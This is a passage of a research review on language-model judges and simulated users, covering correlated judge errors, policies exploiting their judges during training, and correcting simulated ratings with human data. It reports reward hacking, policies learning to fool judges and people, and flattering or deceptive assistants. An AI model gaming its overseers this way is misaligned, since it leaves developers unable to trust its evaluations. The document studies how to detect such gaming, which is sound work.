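Researchers often try to cancel out the biases of individual judges by using a panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labeled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli treated their majority view as correct. The number of independent votes that the panel is worth is

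n_eff = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, n_eff is about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. In the earlier example of two judges who are each wrong 20% of the time, a correlation of 0.39 would make both wrong on about 10% of answers, instead of 4%.

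All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a panel with independent errors. On two other datasets, the panel scored 6.5 and 2.5 points lower than its best member.

Some of these errors may be defensible. A third of the items came from those on which the hundred people disagreed most, and the models could share a reasonable minority reading. A developer also wouldn't know which judge was best without human labels, so a panel may still be safer than a single judge picked blindly. But Kohli's corresponding figures for human annotators were between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. People also repeat one another's errors, but much less than the models do, which weakens the case for replacing people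 with models.

Weighting the votes helps a little. Kohli found that standard methods, such as giving accurate judges more weight, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, also gave less weight to judges that tended to fail on the same questions as the policy or other judges. This improved accuracy by 3.5 points over a simple majority vote.

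### How training exploits the judge's mistakes

The error rates above are for answers that had not been optimized for the judge's approval. During training, a wrong answer that the judge accepts earns the same reward as a right one, so the policy learns to produce more wrong answers that the judge accepts.

Suppose a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers, and a policy faces a question it can't solve. If the policy tries ten different wrong answers, and the judge's verdicts on them are independent, the chance that the judge accepts at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Once the policy has learned to give the accepted answers, the judge will be wrong on 89% of such questions instead of 20%. A second judge with independent errors would still accept only 20% of the answers that fooled the first, so using it for the final evaluation would expose the problem. A second judge with the same errors would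 accept all of them, and one whose errors had a correlation of 0.39 with the first judge's would accept about half. The final evaluation can therefore miss this form of over-optimization when its judge shares errors with the one used in training.

In Zhou's experiment, Qwen3-4B answered school math problems, judged its own answers, and trained on those verdicts. Its approval of its answers rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, approval did not become inflated. Zhou also had other models judge the answers but did not use their verdicts in training.

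| Wrong answers that the judge accepted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own model | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The increase was 20 to 25 points for the Qwen judges, 9 for Llama and 15 for Gemma, which had less room to rise. Some of what the policy learned seems to have worked mainly on judges from its own family, and some on all three families. A researcher who evaluated the policy with any of these judges would have seen progress where there was none.

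Zhou deliberately kept the policy's accuracy low by preventing it from reasoning step by step. The gap between approval and accuracy can't be larger than the share of wrong answers, so a policy that is usually right has fewer errors to exploit. When the policy could reason, it started at 84% accuracy and the gap after training was only 9 points. Zhou also found that a judge told to recompute the answer still accepted 72% of wrong answers, but a judge made to commit to its own answer first accepted only 1%. This works only if the judge can solve the problem, and it helps little with tone or flattery, where there is no single answer to commit to.

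In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) found that, for factual questions, training spreads some of a judge's errors but not others. They trained small models to answer short questions or say "I don't know". When a judge wrongly accepted an answer, the policy mostly memorized it for that question. On the training questions, judges accepted their own policy's wrong answers 34 points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the gap was only 3 points. This fits with Zhou's result if a policy can learn a general way to make bad arithmetic look sound but can't use one false fact that a judge believes to work out the next.

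When a judge rejected correct answers across a whole category, the policy learned to refuse other questions in that category. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, in the training data. The policy then refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had previously known, none of which had appeared in training. A majority vote of five judges caused nearly the same damage, because the judges tended to reject the same kind of answer. The problem did not show up in the policy's overall accuracy or refusal rate.

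A stronger judge is harder to exploit, but it may not be enough. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on flawed rewards, describes a policy trained to answer medical questions, with a judge scoring its answers against a list of criteria. Under a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend under a strong judge, but judges who saw no criteria still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% of the prompts.

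One way to detect such gaming is to use a different judge for the final evaluation. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Qwen policy's answers got credit in the final evaluation only if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all agreed. This catches mistakes that only the training judge makes, but not those that all three share. Many researchers don't vary the judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) notes that researchers doing this kind of work usually treat the training judge as an implementation detail.

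A shared model can even pass on traits unrelated to the task. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) gave a judge a favorite animal and had it score lists of invented syllables or numbers. The policy saw only the scores, but its own preference moved detectably towards the judge's animal in 17 of 46 valid experiments. The judge and the policy had the same base model in these experiments, and the researchers detected no transfer from judges of another family. Inspecting the lists would not have revealed the transfer, though the shifts were small and the models had under two billion parameters.

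### Simulated users and their checkers

There is less evidence about sharing a model between the assistant and the simulated user. The main risk is that the user never says anything the assistant would misread, and misreading can make the assistant fail at its task. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid random sentences in a simulated customer's replies from the agent. Hiding about 40% of the sentences lowered one trained agent's success rate from 53.9% to 41.2%.

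Policies may also adapt to the particular model that plays the user. In a small preliminary test, Bao and colleagues trained one agent with a 20-billion-parameter simulator and another with a 120-billion-parameter one. After four passes through the training data, each agent did better with its own simulator, by 3.9 and 8.8 points, but after eight the ordering reversed. Because of that reversal, the test is only weak evidence that agents adapt to the simulator they train with. It doesn't address the effect of a shared model family, since the agents were Qwen models and the simulators were not.

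When a related model checks a simulator, the two may agree because they share the same errors. Using simulators from several families doesn't remove the problem. Zerhoudi split the errors of six survey simulators from four families into a shared part and a part specific to each. The shared part accounted for 58% of the variance. If every simulator overstates support for a policy by 15 points, comparing their estimates won't reveal the error.

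Disagreement between the simulators still helped identify inaccurate estimates. When one estimate was clearly accurate and another clearly inaccurate, the simulators disagreed more about the inaccurate one 71% of the time for levels within a country and 87% of the time for differences between countries. Disagreement was more informative for differences because about two thirds of the simulators' shared error was the same in every country and so canceled out. Agreement between simulators is therefore better evidence for a comparison between countries than for a level within one.

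*Controllable User Simulation* (2026) checks for circularity more carefully than most papers. After developing simulators based on Gemini, the researchers repeated their tests with GPT-5.6 as the judge and with simulators based on Qwen3. Their preferred method again had the smallest variation in its errors, so that result was not specific to Gemini. The check can't rule out a flaw that all three families share, such as excessive politeness.

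### When a policy can predict its own overseer

If a model acts as its own overseer, whatever seems convincing to the policy will probably convince the overseer too. The policy may therefore find ways to win approval sooner than it would with people, and the study would overstate how easily gaming arises. But the overseer also has the same knowledge as the policy, so it may reject lies that would fool a person, and the study would then understate the danger.

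The evidence that models are especially good at predicting themselves is mixed. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained to predict its own behavior did so better than another model trained on the same behavior. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that without such training, most models' predictions about themselves matched their own behavior no better than they matched other models' behavior. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work suggesting that a model is good at predicting any model similar to it, and is simply most similar to itself.

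Whether the advantage comes from introspection or similarity matters little for gaming, since the policy can anticipate its overseer either way. People are probably harder to anticipate. In Chen, Chen and Li's study of Reddit arguments, models were little better than chance at telling which replies had changed someone's mind. But none of these experiments compares how well a policy predicts a copy of itself with how well it predicts a person on the same task. Prediction also matters less under reinforcement learning, because a policy that tries enough answers will find the ones that earn approval.

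The overseer's leniency may matter more than whether it is a copy of the AI it judges. When Zhou used Llama-3.1-8B as both policy and judge, the judge's approval became much less inflated than with Qwen. Llama initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, compared with Qwen's 65%, so training had fewer accepted errors to reinforce.

When a related model also measures the outcome, the evidence suggests that a study will usually understate gaming, because the overseer scores successful deception and shared mistakes as good answers. The exception is when the policy has more knowledge than the overseer, which may then reject correct answers.

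When outcomes are checked against something independent, such as an answer key, it is unclear whether gaming is more or less common with a copy as the overseer than with people. Finding out would require training the same policy once on a copy's approval and once on people's. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, the shared model may have helped the assistant find replies that its simulated users liked, but it probably mattered less than the prompts that made those users gameable.

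## Checking and correcting simulated results with human data

Some checks on a simulator need no human data. For example, negative control outcomes can reveal that a model is simulating different people in different conditions. But a simulator can pass such checks and still behave unlike people. Researchers can check a simulator against people in four ways, listed from weakest to strongest: asking whether its conversations look natural, running one experiment with people to validate a simulated measure, having people and the simulator respond to the same items, or continuing to collect human labels as training changes the policy.

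### Natural-looking conversations

*CompanionSim* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write both sides of 2,240 conversations between a user and a chatbot. In most, the chatbot had instructions to show a particular behavior, such as claiming to have emotions or a romantic relationship with the user. People then rated the chatbots in these conversations and in 70 real ones on a five-point scale from "fake" to "natural". In the first of two studies, with 628 Americans, the simulated conversations scored 0.23 points higher than the real ones.

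A perfect simulator's conversations would have scored the same as the real ones. The simulated conversations scored higher, so they differed from the real ones in a way that people found natural. The gap in scores came mainly from 39 real conversations that users of the companion app Replika had posted online.

People also judge naturalness one conversation at a time, while fidelity depends on the whole set of conversations. In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks, GPT-4o was much too polite overall, but a rater would have no reason to object to any one of its polite messages because a real customer could have written it.

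Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation can't show how often the behaviors occur naturally. They set the frequencies themselves, at 140 conversations per behavior, to study behaviors that are rare in public datasets. Reading transcripts can still catch obvious problems. For example, Gemini's messages were much longer than real ones until the researchers told it to keep them short.

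### One experiment with people

In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro play a user in 960 five-round conversations with each of four chatbots, which are now old. Three language models checked the chatbots' replies for behaviors that can make a chatbot seem human, such as expressing empathy or claiming to have had a childhood.

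The researchers then tested whether these counts predicted how real users see a chatbot. They prompted one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to show the behaviors often and another to show them rarely, and randomly assigned 1,101 people to talk to one of the two for 10 to 20 minutes. On a questionnaire about human-likeness, the first version averaged 4 out of 5 and the second 3.25. Those who talked to the first version were also more likely to write about it as if it were human.

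A link between the simulated measure and a randomized effect on people is much stronger evidence than a naturalness rating. But the experiment validates only some of the measure's possible uses. The two chatbot versions were designed to differ greatly, so the experiment doesn't show that the measure can separate two ordinary chatbots with similar scores. The versions also differed in many behaviors at once, so the experiment can't show which behaviors mattered.

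It also doesn't show that real users would encounter each behavior as often as the simulated user did. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, used manipulative cues more than twice as often with Akbulut and colleagues' simulated users as with people. A simulation can rank two versions correctly even if its count for either one is far off.

Ibrahim and colleagues also tried GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the simulated user, and tried giving the simulated user a support-seeking or a skeptical personality. The frequencies of individual behaviors changed, but the order of the four broad categories didn't. The order is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of one simulator, although several simulators can make the same error.

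A one-off validation can also become outdated. Researchers can rerun the automated part of this evaluation on every new chatbot, but the human experiment covered only Gemini 1.5 Pro. A newer model might show the same behaviors in a way that people find insincere. Something like this may have happened in CompanionSim, where people found chatbots slightly *less* humanlike when they showed companionship behaviors. The two studies' results may differ because they used different models and behaviors, but another likely reason is that Anthis and colleagues' participants read someone else's conversation, while Ibrahim and colleagues' participants had their own.

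### Correcting a simulated average

A close match between a simulator and people in one setting doesn't justify using the simulator alone in another. Hullman and colleagues describe a test by Egami and colleagues in which predicted labels were 90% accurate, yet an estimate based on them was off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when the labeling errors vary with the variable being studied.

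A safer approach is to measure the simulator's error on a sample and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for this. For an average, the corrected estimate is

(1/N) Σ f(x̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)

Here f is the simulator's rating and y is a person's. The first average covers N items that only the simulator rated, and the second covers n items that both rated. The estimate is the simulated mean minus the average gap between the simulator and people.

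Suppose a simulator rates 10,000 replies and gives them an average approval of 0.72. People and the simulator both rate another 200 replies from the same source, and the simulator averages 0.74 while people average 0.58. The simulator's average on those 200 is 0.16 too high, so the estimate of human approval for the 10,000 replies is 0.72 − 0.16 = 0.56.

The estimate is lower than people's average of 0.58 because the simulator scored those 200 replies slightly higher on average than the 10,000. If the simulator's scores correlate with people's, the 200 were probably a little better than usual.

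The correction requires the 200 replies to be a random sample from the same source as the rest. The simulator's ratings must also be independent of the human ratings used to correct them, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) emphasizes. If a researcher rewrites the simulator's prompt until its ratings match the human ratings on those 200 replies, the gap may still not shrink on the other 10,000. The researcher should tune the prompt on one set of human ratings and measure the gap on another.

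### How much simulated ratings are worth

When these conditions hold, a bad simulator makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The variance of the estimate is approximately

Var(f − y)/n + Var(f)/N

With 10,000 simulated ratings, the second term is tiny. The first depends on the number of human labels and on how much the simulator's error varies between items. A simulator that is always exactly 0.16 too high therefore adds nothing to the first term, while one that is right on average but too high on some items and too low on others adds a lot.

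*PPI++* (2023) improves the method by adding a weight, λ. For an average, the estimate becomes people's average minus λ times the difference between the simulator's averages on the two sets. In the example, this is 0.58 − λ(0.74 − 0.72). Setting λ to 1 gives the original estimate of 0.56, and setting it to 0 leaves out the simulator. The method chooses λ from the data to make the estimate as precise as possible, so the result should almost never be worse than an estimate from the human labels alone.

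The table shows how many human ratings alone would give the same precision as the 200 human and 10,000 simulated ratings combined, if both kinds of rating have the same variance.

| Correlation between simulator and people | Original method | With the best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 909 | 971 |
| 0.5 | 196 | 265 |
| 0.2 | 123 | 208 |

With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of simulated ratings would only raise the figure from 265 to 267. A better simulator or more human labels would help much more.

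The gains in practice have been modest. Broska and colleagues' *mixed subjects design*, described by Hullman and colleagues, uses this method to choose the best combination of human and simulated participants for a given budget. Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The result was at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions alone would have given, a gain of about 13%. If the formula for averages roughly applies, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between simulated and human decisions. Peng and colleagues' digital twins, whose answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with people's, would give a gain of only about 4%.

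Simulating decisions could save little money, and it makes the analysis more complicated. At Lambert's prices for labels, 100,000 simulated decisions would cost less than $1,000, and the 1,275 human decisions they replaced would cost at least $1,275. Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have collected enough human data to measure the simulator's error might be just as happy using the human data alone. They expect larger gains when models label text, because people's labels are more predictable than their behavior. In Wen and colleagues' study, for instance, the test-based reward correlated at 0.59 with people's verdicts on programs, which could make each human verdict as informative as about one and a half verdicts used alone.

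Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, conclude that simulated subjects should amplify human ones rather than fully replace them. Simulations can also help plan a human study. In *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), researchers read simulated respondents' reasoning to check whether different demographic groups would interpret a question the same way. People answer the final questionnaire, so errors in the simulation don't directly affect the results. These errors can still waste effort, because simulations often show effects that people don't, which might lead a researcher to run the wrong experiment.

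### What to match

Human data can correct simulated results only for a quantity that both people and the simulator supplied. If people rate transcripts that a simulated user wrote, their ratings can correct the simulated rater's scores but not the conversation itself, which might have gone differently with a person.

To correct for both, people have to hold their own conversations. The researcher then matches conversations by task, such as changing a flight, and compares the person's final outcome or rating with the simulator's. Zhou and colleagues' customer-service study used this design, with people and simulators attempting the same 165 tasks. The two conversations in each pair will differ in many small ways, which lowers the correlation between their results and makes each simulated conversation less useful.

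Comparing two assistants requires human data on both. Suppose simulated users rate a plain assistant 0.72 and a flattering one 0.80. If both ratings are 0.16 too high, people prefer the flattering assistant by 0.08. But if the plain assistant's rating is 0.16 too high and the flattering one's is 0.26 too high, the corrected ratings are 0.56 and 0.54, and the preference reverses. A researcher who measured the error only for the plain assistant would miss the reversal.

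Researchers also learn little about small groups from the average gap between simulated and human results. If 2% of users reward harmful advice, as in Williams and colleagues' simulation, a random sample of 200 people will include about four of them. Four is far too few to correct the simulated behavior of that group, so a researcher would need to recruit such people deliberately.

### When a model can replace an annotator

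Matched labels can also help researchers decide whether to use a model in place of human annotators. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed a statistical test for this, which needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 labeled items. It works as follows:

1. Set one person aside and, for each item, check whether that person's label or the model's fits the other people's labels better. Ties count for both.
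2. Calculate how often the model does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, who cost more to hire.
4. Repeat this for each person, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

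Suppose the model does at least as well as an expert on 75% of items, and the expert does at least as well as the model on 85%. With ε at 0.2, the model only has to exceed 65%, so with enough items it beats the expert even though it fits the other labels less well. Passing means that the model is good enough to justify its lower cost, not that it is as good as a person.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. With the right prompt, at least one model passed on every dataset except MT-Bench, in which experts compare conversations with two chatbots. Of the ten tasks, that one is the closest to supplying preference labels for RLHF. Results also varied within datasets. When judging emotional support for queer teenagers, every model passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the other nine qualities. Calderon and colleagues therefore advise testing each domain separately.

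*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement that the same people label every item. It replaces one of three human labels with a model's and tests whether agreement falls by more than a small margin. With step-by-step prompting, models passed in 35% of 201 combinations of model and dataset. None passed on persuasiveness, where using a model's label reduced agreement from 0.31 to between 0.01 and 0.18 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This fits the earlier evidence that models are poor at telling which arguments convince people.

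A model can also pass overall and fail for a particular group. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all the annotators, but only one passed in each of 13 demographic groups.

Both tests are unreliable when the human annotators are poor. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a model that labeled items at random could pass when human agreement was below 0.1, so they recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, agreement among human raters on whether a reply showed empathy was just 0.11, so matching them would be very little evidence that a model could judge empathy.

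If a model passes the test, a researcher can use it in place of another annotator from the same group, on the same kind of item. Passing doesn't show that the labels are correct because, as Omar and colleagues point out, the test can't detect errors that the model shares with people. For example, a model will pass if it and the annotators are fooled by the same persuasive wrong answer.

Passing Calderon and colleagues' test doesn't make a model a realistic simulated rater. They prove that, for labels such as "A is better", the ideal model under their test always gives the majority's answer. Labels this consistent can hide over-optimization, as those from AlpacaFarm's single GPT-4 prompt did. The consistency that helps a model pass could therefore also keep it from reproducing what happens when a policy is trained on human labels.

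### Corrections that expire during training

All these methods assume that the labeled items resemble the ones the simulator will rate later. Training breaks this assumption because it changes the policy's answers, shifting them towards ones the simulator overrates. The gap between simulated and human ratings measured before training will therefore tend to understate the gap afterwards.

Zhou's experiment with school math problems shows how large the error can be. The Qwen model's approval of its own answers rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Subtracting the original gap of 52 points from 94% gives an estimated accuracy of 42%, so a developer using this correction would have concluded that training had roughly doubled the model's accuracy. The experiment measured accuracy against an answer key, but the same error can occur with human ratings.

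Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to handle some changes in the mix of items. If training only makes the policy give long answers more often, for example, a developer can give more weight to the long answers that people have already rated. But if the policy starts giving a kind of answer that nobody has rated, the developer has no ratings to reweight. A model that passed the alternative annotator test on the old answers may also fail it on the new ones.

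To check the simulator during training, the developer can keep sampling the current policy's answers and have people rate them. Collecting 200 labels at each of 20 points in training would take 4,000 labels and cost at least $4,000 at Lambert's prices, which is expensive for a small project but cheap compared with labeling all the training data. If the gap between simulated and human ratings starts to grow, the policy is probably exploiting the simulator, and the developer can stop training or retrain the simulator. The developer needs to keep some human labels out of the retraining data to measure the new gap independently.

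Even fresh human labels can mislead, because the policy may learn to fool people too, as it did in Wen and colleagues' programming task. A correction based on these labels would accurately estimate human approval but miss the decline in people's ability to spot mistakes. At least some labels should come from people with more time and better tools, or from people who already know the outcome, as in Liang and colleagues' study.

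### Checking harmful behavior ethically

Checking simulated results with human participants is hardest to justify when an assistant might encourage a relapse or deepen a delusion. An ethics board approved Ibrahim and colleagues' study, in which talking to a humanlike chatbot posed little risk. Anthis and colleagues' institution has no such board, so they relied on its internal legal and ethics review. For research on serious harm, an independent board would be better, since a company has an interest in how its own products are tested.

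Researchers could reduce the risk by having people read harmful conversations instead of taking part in them. Participants could rate advice given to a fictional person with a gambling problem, which would give some evidence of how many people approve of harmful advice. But reading about someone else's urge to gamble is very different from having one, and the contrast between CompanionSim's results and those of Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that readers' reactions can be poor predictors of users' reactions.

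Researchers can also study the same process with lower stakes. For example, an assistant could hide the failure of an imaginary booking, and the researchers could tell participants the truth before they leave. This works well for deception about facts but less well for emotional dependence, where much of the harm comes from the user's real circumstances. Researchers also can't assume that a correction measured on mild cases applies to severe ones, just as they can't assume that one measured before training applies afterwards.

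Researchers can also test a simulator on past conversations, which avoids exposing anyone to new harm. With the users' consent, they can give the simulator the start of a real harmful conversation and compare its next message with what the user wrote. Anthis and colleagues warn that compelling people to share their chat histories would raise its own ethical concerns. Relying on volunteers avoids this, but the people most harmed may be the least willing or able to take part.

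When an experiment must expose people to some risk, prediction-powered inference can reduce the number of participants needed. If the simulator's ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with people's, about 150 participants can give the same precision as 200.

People in crisis need protection most and are the hardest group to study. Excluding them from an experiment is usually right, but it leaves simulations of them unchecked. Clinicians, or people who have recovered from an addiction, could review how a simulated user responds to harmful advice. They might recognize a caricature that other raters would accept, but they couldn't determine how many people in crisis would follow the advice.
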